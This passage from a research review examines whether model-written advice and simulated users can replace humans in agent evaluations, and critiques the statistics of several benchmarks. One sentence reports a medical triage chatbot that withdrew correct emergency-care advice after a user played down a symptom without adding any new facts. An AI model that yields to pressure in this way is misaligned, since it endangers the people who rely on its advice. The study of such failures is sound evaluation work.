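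How often a model speaks is a poor measure of whether people want to hear from it. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) therefore tracks both how often an assistant makes proposals and how often users accept them. Frequent proposals with few acceptances suggest that the assistant makes too many.

*HALO* (2026) has annotators judge both interventions and silences, and compares pairs of models at the same moments. Qwen3.8-27B intervened 27 points more often than Qwen3.5-9B, and its decisions were acceptable 14 points more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened 29 points more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but its decisions were acceptable 15 points less often. The models differ in other ways, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of intervening more. However, compared with Flash, Pro gained only 6 points from interventions that annotators accepted and lost 21 points by intervening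 when they would have preferred silence.

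## Wording, and agents trained on the same model's wording

Two advisers can speak at the same moments and convey the same content, yet word it differently. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 wrote the pool of paraphrases that one of the five agents learned from, and it also advised all five during the test. That agent got the highest score, and its familiarity with GPT-4's wording may have helped.

### Variety or familiarity

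Xi and colleagues attribute that agent's lead to the variety of wordings it had seen for the same advice, which prepared it for new ones. But the agent may also have learned GPT-4's habits of phrasing, such as "Up until now, you're doing wonderfully." Unlike variety, familiarity with those habits wouldn't help the agent if people advised it.

The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because all the varied language in training came from GPT-4. The Messenger result has the same weakness, because agents that coped badly with GPT-4's varied sentences were trained on GPT-4's rewordings to fix the problem. A better test would train one agent on GPT-4's rewordings and another on the same number of rewordings written by people, then test both agents on both kinds of wording.

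The agent's training didn't fully match the test, though. At every training step it got two reworded sentences, one after the other, whereas in the test GPT-4 could merge the two sentences, shorten them or say nothing.

### Testing each agent in its own language

Xi and colleagues partly addressed the problem with a check in which each HomeGrid agent received the kind of language it was trained with. The agent trained without language received an empty string.

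| Advice in HomeGrid training | Tested in training language | Tested with live GPT-4 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.235 | 0.212 | 0.023 |
| Hindsight, templates | 0.260 | 0.246 | 0.014 |
| Foresight, templates | 0.305 | 0.262 | 0.043 |
| Both, templates | 0.325 | 0.285 | 0.040 |
| Both, reworded by GPT-4 | 0.472 | 0.442 | 0.030 |

Every score falls by 5% to 14% with live GPT-4, but the agents stay in the same order. The best agent's lead over the agent trained on both kinds of template is 0.157 with live GPT-4 and barely shrinks, to 0.147, in the matched test, where each agent gets the kind of language it was trained on. So the lead isn't mainly a result of the others' trouble with unfamiliar wording.

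This doesn't remove the circularity, however. In both columns the best agent receives GPT-4's sentences, either generated live or drawn from the pool, so neither column shows how it would perform with sentences from anyone else.

In Messenger, the check used agents that had learned a new task from 20 episodes. GPT-4 had reworded all the training advice. In the matched test, each agent kept the same kind of advice while learning the new task and during the test. Outside the matched test, every agent learned the new task with both kinds of advice and then took live advice from GPT-4.

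| Advice in original Messenger training | Same kind throughout | Both kinds, then live GPT-4 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.323 | 0.270 | 0.053 |
| Hindsight | 0.450 | 0.378 | 0.072 |
| Foresight | 0.512 | 0.464 | 0.048 |
| Both | 0.623 | 0.608 | 0.015 |

The order is the same here too. The hindsight agent did worse after the switch, even though the switch gave it access to more information. It had already been trained on GPT-4's style, but that didn't protect it against a change in the kind of advice.

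The agent trained without language is an awkward baseline when GPT-4 gives the advice, because it had never learned to read GPT-4's sentences in HomeGrid and had only 20 episodes to learn in Messenger. It scores higher without advice, and against that score the best agent's advantage shrinks from 0.230 to 0.207 in HomeGrid and from 0.338 to 0.285 in Messenger. Language still helps a lot, but less than the comparison with GPT-4's advice suggests.

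### Agents that shrug off bad advice

Xi and colleagues also tested agents with no feedback and with misleading feedback at every step. In each case, the agent trained on both kinds of reworded feedback did about as well as, or better than, the one trained without language.

Ignoring misleading advice is useful in a household robot, but it makes an agent a poor instrument for judging advisers, because nobody can tell from its score that the advice was misleading. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of episodes with good advice and 40% with no advice. When the advice is misleading, the trusting agent drops to 10%, while the robust agent ignores it and stays at 40%. Each agent is then tested with each of two advisers. Both advisers give good advice in half the episodes, but in the other half one says nothing and the other misleads.

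| Agent | Adviser silent in half the episodes | Adviser misleading in half |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 50% | 35% |
| Robust | 50% | 50% |

A researcher who had only the robust agent would find the advisers equally good. If human advisers also produced 50%, the researcher would accept either as a replacement for them.

The *FOSSIL* agents whose performance collapsed when they received random sentences relied much more on the advice. McCallum and colleagues also trained agents with two additions, numerical rewards and learning to predict the upcoming feedback. These agents kept 70–80% of their original performance, though neither addition helped on its own. How well an agent can expose a bad adviser therefore depends on the agent's design. A researcher comparing advisers would do well to include at least one agent that performs worse when given bad advice.

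Some robots go further and ignore language altogether. Vision-language-action models control a robot from camera images and a written instruction, and many researchers test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that changing the instruction had little effect on such models, and then that they tended to ignore it completely. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), the models' outputs stayed the same when the instruction was corrupted or consisted of meaningless tokens. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) describes a similar test in which the instruction named a different valid target in the same scene, but the robots mostly went for the original one.

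An agent that ignores advice would score the same whether the advice came from a person or GPT-4, or was gibberish. An unchanged score after rewording is therefore weak evidence that wording doesn't matter, unless the researcher has also changed the meaning of the advice and seen the agent's behavior change.

### From synthetic wording to human wording

*Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text* (Hill, Mokrá and colleagues, 2020) is an older, direct test of agents that learn from synthetic language and then receive instructions from people. The researchers trained agents in a simulated 3D room on template instructions such as "Put a train on the bed." They then tested the agents on instructions that people had typed after looking at the room. The templates used 19 different words, while the people used 180.

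Some agents read the instruction using BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of text. For some agents, Hill and colleagues added typing errors to the training templates by replacing 1% of characters with ones from neighboring keys. The table gives success rates for three of the agents.

| Agent | Templates | Both nouns replaced by synonyms | Typed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, simplest version | 99% | 57% | 49% |
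| No pretraining, trained with typos | 97% | 13% | 56% |
| BERT with an extra trained layer and typos | 98% | 70% | 70% |

The best agent lost 28 points when people wrote the instructions, and the weakest of those Hill and colleagues tried fell to 36%. The synonym test also ranked the agents in the top two rows in the wrong order. The simple BERT agent scored 44 points higher than the agent without pretraining on that test, but 7 points lower with instructions from people. GPT-4's rewordings may be a better guide because they are more varied than synonyms slotted into a template, but a test with many unfamiliar words can still miss what makes human language hard.

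A test written in GPT-4's wording can miss an agent's trouble with typing errors. GPT-4 rarely misspells anything, so an agent trained and tested on its wording gets no practice with errors and loses no points for lacking it. The best agent scored 70% on the human instructions, but would have scored only 43% without typos in its training.

People also give wrong instructions. One participant called the toy train a tractor, which a model adviser with access to the true state would not have done. When five other people tried to carry out the typed instructions, they succeeded only 69% of the time. Wrong instructions therefore account for part of the 28-point loss, and a perfect reader wouldn't have avoided that part.

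A newer study, *Robots Ask the Way* (Sacco, Scofano and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the test missing from HomeGrid, because its robot learned from one language model's wording and then took directions from people. The simulated robot searches a home for one resident and can ask the others whether they have seen that person. The part that interprets their answers learned from 7,000 reports worded by the model Qwen3-8B. In the human test, the simulation paused whenever the robot asked a question, and a participant answered.

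| Source of directions | Found the person | Found and followed the person |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 78% | 20% |
| People | 72% | 23% |

Sacco and colleagues conclude that the robot copes very well with colloquial language. The result is encouraging, but only 100 episodes involved people, so each human figure has a standard error of about 4 points and neither difference is clearly real. Comparable robots that couldn't ask for directions found the person in 70–71% of episodes, so human directions may have added very little to the search. On the stricter measure, robots that couldn't ask managed 14–16%, and human directions did help.

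The people's answers were vaguer than the model's. Qwen3-8B gave distances and headings, such as "about 3 meters in front of me", while one participant said "I met him 10 seconds ago." This may have done little harm because the robot didn't depend much on precise answers. When Sacco and colleagues hid the target's last known location from a version of the robot that normally received exact data, its rate of finding people fell by only 1 point. Vague advice would be a bigger problem for an agent that has to open one particular drawer.

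### What people leave unsaid

Rewording a template usually keeps everything in it explicit, whereas people often leave parts out. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, showed 50 people videos of 15 tasks and asked how they would tell another person to do each one. The instructions averaged 9.1 words for single-step tasks and only 15.8 for tasks with three or more steps, because people wrote things like "I want the objects sorted by color" instead of listing every move. People directly specified 89% of the actions, objects and destinations in the single-step tasks but 27% in the longest tasks, where much of the rest had to come from the scene.

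Xu and Wu then had a language model write instructions in these human forms and gave them to π0.5, a vision-language-action model, on up to 120 simulated tasks.

| Form of the instruction | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Every action, object and destination named | 38.0% |
| Objects and places described by their look or position | 35.2% |
| Desired result stated instead of the action | 33.5% |
| Objects and destinations left out | 26.9% |
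| Only the general intention stated | 22.8% |

The robot coped fairly well when it could find the missing detail by looking, but lost 15 points when it had to work out the goal for itself. Because a model wrote the test sentences, these figures measure the effect of human-like omissions, not of human wording as a whole. They are still a reason for caution about tests with GPT-4. For example, the one rewording of "Pedal to open the recycling bin" that Xi and colleagues print still includes the instruction to pedal.

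Small changes of wording can matter even when an instruction leaves nothing out. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, found that π0.5 turned on a stove 100% of the time when told to "switch on the stove" and 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate." A related model, π0, had been trained on rephrased instructions to make it less sensitive to wording, but changing a single word still shifted its success rate by up to 61 points. Writing "pepsi" instead of "Pepsi" raised the rate by 44 points. These are extreme cases, because Watts and Cui looked for large effects, but they show that training on rewordings, which also produced the best HomeGrid agent, can leave an agent very sensitive to wording.

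Watts and Cui's remedy is to put a language model between the user and the robot. It rewrites each request once, using rules distilled from wordings that had worked before, such as never changing "plate" to "dish". On twelve tasks that hadn't contributed to the rules, this raised π0's success by 16% to 27% in relative terms over a range of phrasings, some written by people, without changing the robot itself. This helps users, but it also means that a model adviser whose wording suits the agent can make the agent look better than it would with the people the adviser replaces.

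The drop in success on unfamiliar instructions also appears outside simulation. In a small trial in *RoboFollow* (2026), a real robot arm succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts with instructions from its training and 6 of 40 with new ones. The new set had more picking and less stacking, but success was lower on new instructions for both types, falling from 70% to 20% for picking and from 30% to 0% for stacking. Each set had only eight instructions, so some of the gap may come from the particular tasks.

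Probably no single correction would turn model wording into human wording. People's directions in the navigation study were simpler than the model's. But *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025), which compares questions for reading-comprehension tests, found that people wrote longer questions, averaging 27 words against the models' 18. Telling GPT-4 to be brief would bring it closer to people when writing directions and further from them when writing test questions. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) similarly warns that a robot's score for "language robustness" depends heavily on how researchers constructed the rewordings.

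### How fully models use feedback

HomeGrid's agents are small networks that left most of the information in their advice unused. Large language models process text far better, but they also fail to use all the information they are given. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each problem. After every wrong answer, a second model, GPT-4.1 mini, explained the mistake. This second model had the correct answer, and often a full solution, but a filter kept the final answer out of its feedback.

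The feedback helped Llama-4-Maverick reach 73.3% on AIME, a set of competition math problems, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But every model leveled off below the accuracy it would have reached by using all the feedback, and even the best were 15–25% short on AIME. Jiang and colleagues had another model classify the problems that two versions of Claude 3.7 never solved. Depending on the test and the version, it attributed 63% to 100% of these failures to Claude not using clear and accurate feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample.

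These models date from early 2025, and current ones may take advice better. Where the problem persists, the results of an agent that ignores some of the advice will show only part of the difference between a good adviser and a mediocre one. The problem could also affect rankings. Different models got stuck on different questions, so the same advice can help some agents and not others.

Long exchanges may make feedback less effective. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) reports that models used less of the feedback as a ten-turn conversation about logic puzzles went on, partly because the earlier dialogue accumulated. An adviser that comments at every step adds to that dialogue faster than a person who speaks occasionally.

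### Advice from the same family of models

If the agent is itself a language model, it could respond better to text from a model in its own family, as when one GPT model advises another. There seems to be no direct test of this for advice. The nearest evidence comes from Jiang and colleagues, who also had Llama models write their own feedback after being given the correct answer. The Llama models did better with feedback from GPT-4.1 mini than with their own, so any benefit from matching style was too small to outweigh the stronger model's better explanations. The comparison doesn't rule out such a benefit, because it changed the quality of the feedback along with its source.

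A cleaner test would cross two agents with two advisers. Both advisers would reword the same templates, and a person would check that neither had dropped or added anything. The results might look like these invented ones:

| Agent | Advice worded by model G | Advice worded by model C |
|---|---|---|
| Built on G | 62% | 57% |
| Built on C | 55% | 58% |

Each agent does better with wording from its own model family, by 5 and 3 points, for an average advantage of 4 points. Clearer writing by G would not explain this on its own, because both agents would then do better with G's wording. The advantage is enough to change the winner, since the agent built on G leads by 7 points when G gives the advice and trails by 1 when C does.

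## Model advice and human advice compared on the same tasks

Researchers can test whether a model can replace a human adviser by stopping an agent partway through a task, getting advice from both a person and a model, and comparing how the agent does with each. Wang and colleagues did this in 2023 as a check on MINT, and others have since cited the result as a reason to use model advisers.

### GPT-4 and human annotators in MINT

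MINT has 586 tasks: 316 in reasoning (mostly math), 136 in programming and 134 household chores in ALFWorld. In each of up to five turns, the agent can run Python code or propose a solution, but it can propose only two solutions in total. In the basic version, the simulated user says only "Your answer is wrong" if the first proposal fails. In the version with advice, GPT-4 also comments after each turn. GPT-4 was prompted to guide the agent like a teacher, without giving away the solution. By default, GPT-4 didn't have the solution.

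To compare human comments with GPT-4's, Wang and colleagues took 113 attempts by eight models, picked a random turn in each, and removed everything after it. One of two annotators then wrote the next comment "as if interacting with ChatGPT." Two other annotators compared it with GPT-4's comment at the same point.

| Annotators' verdict | Which is more helpful? | Which is more human-like? |
|---|---|---|
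| GPT-4's comment | 54.9% | 22.1% |
| Both equally | 36.3% | 69.9% |
| The human comment | 8.8% | 8.0% |

GPT-3.5 then continued the attempts, solving 32.7% of the tasks after a human comment and 33.6% after one from GPT-4. Wang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's feedback is as helpful as human feedback.

With 113 attempts, those percentages are 37 and 38 solved tasks. If the two sets of results were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about plus or minus 12 points. Because both kinds of comment were tested on the same attempts, the margin is smaller, by an amount that depends on how many tasks GPT-3.5 solved with only one of the two comments. Wang and colleagues don't report that number. They also don't report how GPT-3.5 did on these attempts without a comment, so we can't tell whether either kind helped.

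The annotators preferred GPT-4's comments six times as often as the human ones, yet GPT-3.5 solved only one more task with GPT-4's comments than with the human ones. Perhaps the annotators liked thorough explanations that GPT-3.5 couldn't use. Either way, readers' opinions of advice are a poor substitute for measuring what the agent does with it.

The judgments of human likeness are also easy to overinterpret. In 92% of pairs, the annotators did not pick the human comment as more human-like. They judged whether the text resembled the way people write, and two comments can both sound human while recommending different things. The human commenters had read the attempt so far, which apparently included GPT-4's earlier comments. They may have picked up its style, and they were advising an agent that GPT-4 had already steered. They had to write something every time, so the comparison can't show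 when a person would have stayed silent. Wang and colleagues don't say who the annotators were or how much they knew about the subjects.

Even if human and model advice are equally helpful on average, they might help the agent solve different tasks. For example, a person might spot the faulty line while GPT-4 explains a better method. If GPT-4's advice is more helpful, as the annotators thought, a test that uses it will overstate how well agents do with people. A small advantage can also grow over several turns. Suppose each human comment leads the agent to solve 20% of the tasks still unsolved, and each GPT-4 comment 25%. The gap is 5 points after one comment and 9 points after four, when the agent has solved 59% of the initially unsolved tasks with the person and 68% with GPT-4.

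### The same agent with seven advisers

Wang and colleagues also kept GPT-3.5 as the agent and changed the model that advised it. Without advice, GPT-3.5 solved 36.2% of the tasks.

| Adviser | Adviser's own success rate | GPT-3.5 with its advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.5% | 51.4% | +15.2 |
| Claude Instant | 45.9% | 37.7% | +1.5 |
| GPT-3.5, 16k version | 40.3% | 25.8% | −10.4 |
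| CodeLlama-34b | 28.2% | 38.6% | +2.4 |
| Llama-2-70b | 26.4% | 35.7% | −0.5 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 17.9% | 22.2% | −14.0 |
| CodeLlama-34b-Instruct | 17.1% | 39.4% | +3.2 |

The same agent scored from 22.2% to 51.4% on the same tasks, depending on its adviser. By comparison, when GPT-4 was the adviser, the three best agents other than GPT-4 scored within 2.4 points of each other. A benchmark score with advice therefore reflects both the agent and the adviser, and it makes little sense to report it without naming the adviser.

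How well a model solved the tasks was a poor predictor of how well it advised. GPT-4 was best at both, but CodeLlama-34b-Instruct was the second-best adviser despite being the worst of the seven models at solving the tasks. Kendall's τ between the two rankings is 0.24, and it falls to −0.07 without GPT-4. Choosing the strongest model as the adviser therefore does not guarantee good advice, or advice as good as a human's.

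The comparison with people found no difference between their advice and GPT-4's, but it might also have missed a difference between GPT-4 and Llama-2-70b-chat, the worst adviser in the table. In this experiment, replacing GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat at every turn lowered GPT-3.5's score by 29 points. A comment can help after at most four turns in each attempt, so if those turns all matter equally, replacing one comment would lower the score by about 7 points. The comparison with people used 113 attempts, and chance variation could easily hide a difference of that size.

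When GPT-4 advised itself, its success rate went from 69.5% to 68.8%, while all the other agents gained between 1.7 and 17.2 points from its advice. A second copy of GPT-4 without the solution probably had little to add, so this result doesn't show that GPT-4 was unable to use advice. A person who knew the subject might have helped it.

Giving the adviser the solution doesn't reliably improve its advice. In programming, GPT-3.5 gained 18.4 points when GPT-4 had the correct solution and 9.6 when it didn't. In ALFWorld, the agent gained 24.6 points when the adviser didn't have the solution and lost 9.0 when it did. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing the agent's actions with the reference path confused the adviser once the agent had left that path. The planner in HomeGrid avoids this problem because it works out the next action from wherever the agent is.

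### Experts, novices and real programmers

In *ConvCodeWorld*, Han, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o play two kinds of adviser to agents that write Python programs. The novice mostly restated error messages, while the expert could compare the agent's program with a correct one. The agents had ten turns to solve each of 1,140 problems. The results below are from the version in which the agents saw compiler errors but no test results.

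| Agent | Solved with the novice | Solved with the expert |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.8% | 82.3% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 33.2% | 84.4% |

GPT-4o led by 17.6 points with the novice's advice and trailed by 2.1 with the expert's. The second gap is small enough that the agents may be tied, but even then the expert's advice removed GPT-4o's lead. To know whether the novice or expert results better predict results with programmers, we would need to know how much programmers notice and explain.

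The form of the advice can matter as much as the adviser's expertise. In *When Benchmarks Talk*, Pan, Shar and colleagues (2025) removed details from programming problems and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet play a user who knew the full problem and a correct solution. On one set of problems, ten agents passed an average of 65.5% of test cases when the user wrote a paragraph of feedback, but 18.3% when the user could only rephrase the original request. Some agents' rankings on these problems also differed by four places from their rankings in a test that gave them the full description and no feedback.

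Pan and colleagues also checked whether each comment was right about whether the program worked. When the feedback was a sentence or a paragraph, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as an agent, improved its program as often after wrong verdicts as after right ones. This may be because a comment with the wrong verdict could still supply a missing detail.

Neither experiment had people advise the agents. Han and colleagues justify using GPT-4o partly by citing the human comparison in MINT, although that comparison tested an earlier model and a single turn. They also had two people rate GPT-4o's expert comments and real users' comments from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The raters found 55% of GPT-4o's comments and 35% of the users' comments helpful. They judged that 25% of GPT-4o's comments and 30% of the users' resembled a human expert's.

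The comments came from different conversations, so the raters weren't comparing advice on the same problem. Han and colleagues don't give the sample size, but all four percentages are multiples of five, so there may have been as few as 20 comments from each source. In that case, the helpfulness result would be 11 comments against 7. It still agrees with the annotators' preferences in MINT, which also suggest that a model gives more help than ordinary users do.

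Records of real work show how programmers respond to agents when nobody has asked for feedback. In *SWE-chat* (2026), users objected to or corrected the agent's output in nearly half of turns, while the agents asked for clarification in about 3%. The most common request was for help understanding existing code, which a benchmark that only asks for new programs would miss. *SWE-Together* (2026) builds tests from similar recorded sessions and ties each simulated correction to what the user did in the original session. This should make the content of the advice more realistic, but the simulated user still has to adapt when a new agent makes a mistake that the original agent didn't.

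### A model that teaches a robot arm

In robotics, Werner and colleagues compared their teacher, written by a language model, with the human teacher in CEILing. Both taught a simulated robot arm the same four tasks: pushing a button, closing a microwave, unplugging a charger and taking the lid off a saucepan.

| Teacher | Training episodes | Average success | Closing the microwave | Share of feedback that was corrections |
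|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 100 | 91% | 92% | 17% |
| Model | 100 | 85% | 70% | 32% |
| Model | 400 | 93% | 82% | 23% |

Werner and colleagues write that their results suggest "LLMs can teach agents as effectively as humans." The model matched the person's average only with four times as many episodes. If episodes were about equally long, it also made more than five times as many corrections. With equal training, the person was 6 points ahead, although results varied enough between runs that this gap isn't certain. The claim is reasonable for someone who wants a trained robot and can run a model all night, but it would mislead someone who wants to know how quickly the robot learns from people.

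Werner and colleagues also took the human results from the original CEILing paper instead of running a new trial alongside the model. They kept the set-up the same, but differences in implementation could still account for some of the gap, whether it favours the model or the humans.

The model's program received exact object positions from the simulator, but no information about the objects' sizes or which movements the arm could physically make. It tried to close the microwave by the handle, although pushing anywhere on the door would have worked. A human teacher would see this immediately, which probably explains part of the 22-point gap on that task after 100 episodes. An average over four tasks can therefore hide the situations in which a model is a bad replacement for a human.

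*From Memory to Skills* tested Opus 4.7 Max as a coach but didn't compare it with a human coach. Compared with training without the model's comments, the success rate rose by 13.8 percentage points in knowledge work, 7.7 in software engineering, 2.6 in coding problems and 1.5 in information retrieval, and didn't change in math. The percentages fit test sets of 58, 26, 39, 65 and 100 tasks respectively, so the gains would be eight, two, one, one and zero tasks. The gains outside knowledge work could easily be due to chance.

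The results are evidence that a model's comments can be useful for training, at least in knowledge work. It is unknown whether a human coach would have produced the same gains. One reason to expect a difference is that the system converted each comment into a score, with a quarter of the weight on how satisfied the user seemed, so a gruff coach's comments could have led to a lower score for the same work.

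### Human advice isn't fixed either

The quality of human advice depends on what people understand about the agent, although comparisons like these treat it as a fixed standard. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) had 150 people teach a virtual robot to solve a puzzle game. Some received feedback on how their teaching intentions fitted the way the robot learned. They taught it better than people who were told only how well the robot was doing or received no feedback. A model could therefore match untrained advisers but do worse than the same people after a short briefing. Anyone who reports that a model is "as good as humans" should state what those people knew about the agent.

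Tutoring studies compare human and model feedback more often, though with students instead of agents, and their results are mixed. *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback* (2026) cites several studies in which students did as well or better with feedback from a model, along with some negative findings. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) cites evidence that human feedback still leads to better performance, and another study in which students preferred it. If the better source of feedback varies this much between groups of students, it may well vary between agents too.

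### What equal helpfulness would justify

If a larger study found that an agent succeeds equally often with human and model advice, researchers could use the model to estimate that agent's success rate on similar tasks with people like those in the study. They could also use the model to produce training data, for which the advice only has to be useful.

The result may not hold for another agent, which might make better use of GPT-4's comments than GPT-3.5 does. Showing which agent is better therefore requires testing several agents, each with both kinds of advice.

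Equal helpfulness is even weaker evidence that the model behaves like any particular person. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes a related test in which a model saw some of a buyer's choices between pairs of descriptions and predicted the rest. It was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper describes this accuracy as too low for the model to replace human evaluation. Choosing between two descriptions is also much simpler than deciding what to tell an agent.

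Han and colleagues recorded GPT-4o's comments on programs written by one weak model, CodeLlama-7B, and had every other agent try to repair those programs using the recorded comments. The resulting rankings agreed closely with those from live advice, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.99. This suggests that researchers could affordably test several agents with human advice by having people comment on a fixed set of programs and reusing those comments for every agent.

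At success rates like those in MINT, testing about 680 programs would reduce the margin of error on the difference between human and model advice to 5 percentage points. The margin would be smaller if each agent tried the same programs with both kinds of advice. At 96 seconds per comment, people would need about 18 hours to write the comments. The test would show whether agents rank in the same order with human and model comments on a single turn, but it wouldn't cover longer exchanges, where the agent's reply changes what the person says next.

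## From advice on single steps to dialogue with users

The human comparison in MINT covered one comment at a time. But many agents serve a user who says what they want, answers the agent's questions, reacts to its mistakes and ends the conversation. A language model that plays this user can differ from a person in many more ways than a model adviser that rewords two sentences.

### What a user does that an adviser doesn't

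In HomeGrid, the environment set the task and GPT-4 only commented on how to do it. A customer-service agent, however, doesn't know the task until the customer explains it. If a customer wants to return a kettle and exchange a lamp but mentions only the kettle, the agent can handle the return perfectly and still fail the task.

A user also gives information gradually. Somebody with a faulty lamp might start with "my lamp doesn't work", give their name when asked, and then spend a minute looking for the order number.

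A user can react to an error only after noticing it. The HomeGrid planner detected every departure from its plan, but a customer sees only what the agent writes and may approve the wrong lamp without realizing it.

The user also decides when to stop. In *SIM-UT* (2026), a test of medical triage chatbots, the simulated users could talk for up to ten turns, and those who chose to leave early did so mainly because they were satisfied with the answer. Real patients also leave because they are confused or fed up, and a test whose users rarely do so will miss those failures. Users can also influence the advice. In one conversation from the same test, the chatbot correctly told the user to get emergency care, but withdrew that advice after the user played down the symptom without adding any new facts.

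### How τ-bench works

The two largest comparisons of simulated and real customers both use *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent can use tools to read and change a database, and it must follow a written company policy. The simulated user, originally GPT-4, has a private instruction describing who the customer is and what they want. The two exchange messages until the user sends a stop signal.

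In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the agent can do only the return or the exchange, the customer wants whichever saves more money, and wants to know both amounts. The agent passes only if it returns the bottle, changes nothing else in the database, and mentions the figures 54.04 and 41.64 to the customer. A program checks the final database and searches the agent's messages for the figures, so nobody has to judge the conversation. However, an agent can break the policy and still pass, for example by making the return without asking the customer to confirm it.

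Yao and colleagues refined the instructions by running the tasks with a GPT-4 Turbo agent and rewriting anything ambiguous until each task had only one correct outcome. This makes the scoring fair, but trial runs with simulated users can't reveal what a person might misread.

Even with identical instructions, an agent's results vary a lot between attempts. A GPT-4o agent completed 61% of the retail tasks on average, but its chance of completing the same task eight times in a row was below 25%. Yao and colleagues had set the agent to choose its most probable words and the simulated user to choose more randomly, so much of the variation probably started with the simulated user's wording. This suggests that small differences between users can determine whether an agent succeeds.

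### Errors that an average hides

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues ran two experiments for *Lost in Simulation*, which came out in January 2026. The version published that July has the same main findings. In the first experiment, they kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer.

| Simulated user | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.0% |
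| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

The gap of almost 9 points between the top and bottom rows is probably not due to chance, since the standard deviation between runs was at most about 3.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be better at playing a customer, or its training data may have included the public tasks.

In the second experiment, people played the customer. Seshadri and colleagues ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and user, then picked three tasks at each of six success rates, from 0% to 100%. Each participant tried four of these 18 tasks with the GPT-4o agent. The researchers removed names and personality hints from the instructions so that neither people nor models would act out a character.

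Their calibration error weights each difficulty level by its share of the human conversations:

Σ wᵢ |pᵢ − mᵢ|,

where wᵢ is that share for level i, and pᵢ and mᵢ are the agent's success rates there with people and with the simulated user.

The agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with participants in the United States. With the simulated user it succeeded in 50.0%, which follows from picking tasks evenly between 0% and 100%. The averages are less than 5 points apart, but the calibration error is 15.1 points. These were the two worst levels:

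| Success with the simulated user | Success with people | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30.8% | 30.8 points |
| 60% | 39.0% | 21.0 points |

These gaps average 25.9 points. The six levels have roughly equal weight, so these two account for about 8.6 of the 15.1 points, and the other four were off by an average of about 10 points.

Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated users make the hardest tasks look too hard and moderately difficult ones too easy. The evidence for the second claim is better. They chose the hardest tasks, those at the 0% level, because the agent had failed all five simulated runs, so its success rate with people could not be lower. Some of those failures may also have been bad luck. An agent with a true success rate of 30% on a task has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of failing five times in a row. New simulated runs of the same tasks would show how much of the 30.8-point gap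 is real.

The agent must have done worse with people than with the simulated user at nearly every level other than 0%. If the six levels are weighted equally, the gaps add up to about 91 points in absolute value. With their signs, they add up to −29, because results with people averaged 4.8 points lower. Without the 0% level, the two totals are about 60 and −60, so nearly all the remaining gaps must be negative. The simulated user was therefore too easy, except on the tasks that never succeeded in simulation.

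### Which customers the simulation fits

Seshadri and colleagues recruited about 40 people for each group in the table below, except the oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers, which had 22.

| Participants | Age | Calibration error | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 18–34 | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| | 35–54 | 11.3 | 52.2% |
| | 55+ | 14.5 | 52.1% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18–34 | 18.9 | 41.0% |
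| | 35–54 | 21.6 | 39.9% |
| | 55+ | 20.5 | 33.4% |
| India | 18–34 | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| Kenya | 18–34 | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 18–34 | 17.6 | 43.7% |

Across all ages, the agent completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The calibration errors were 11.7 and 20.3, respectively. A company that relied on the simulated success rate of 50% would be almost right on average for the first group but would overestimate success by about 11 points for the second. The difference in success remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, and it was largest among people over 55. A common failure was taking the right kind of action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item. This happened in 25.2% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.0% with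 speakers of African American Vernacular English.

The study can't show that dialect itself caused the difference, because all the Standard American English speakers were white and all the African American Vernacular English speakers were Black. The differences in success between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

The calibration errors for single groups are also less precise than they look. Forty people with four tasks each provide only about 27 conversations per difficulty level. With so few, chance would produce a calibration error of about 7 points even if the simulated success rates were exactly right, so the difference between 13.0 and 15.6 means little. The comparison between the two dialects across all ages uses about three times as much data and is more convincing.

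The simulated and real conversations had similar numbers of turns and words per turn. But the simulated user asked questions in 18.8% of its turns, compared with 9.8% for people, and used words such as "please" or "sorry" in 39.2%, compared with 19.9% for people.

The researchers also read 45 failed conversations of each kind and decided who was to blame.

| Cause of failure | Simulated user | People |
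|---|---|---|
| Agent | 22 | 11 |
| User | 18 | 28 |
| Both | 1 | 5 |
| Other | 4 | 1 |

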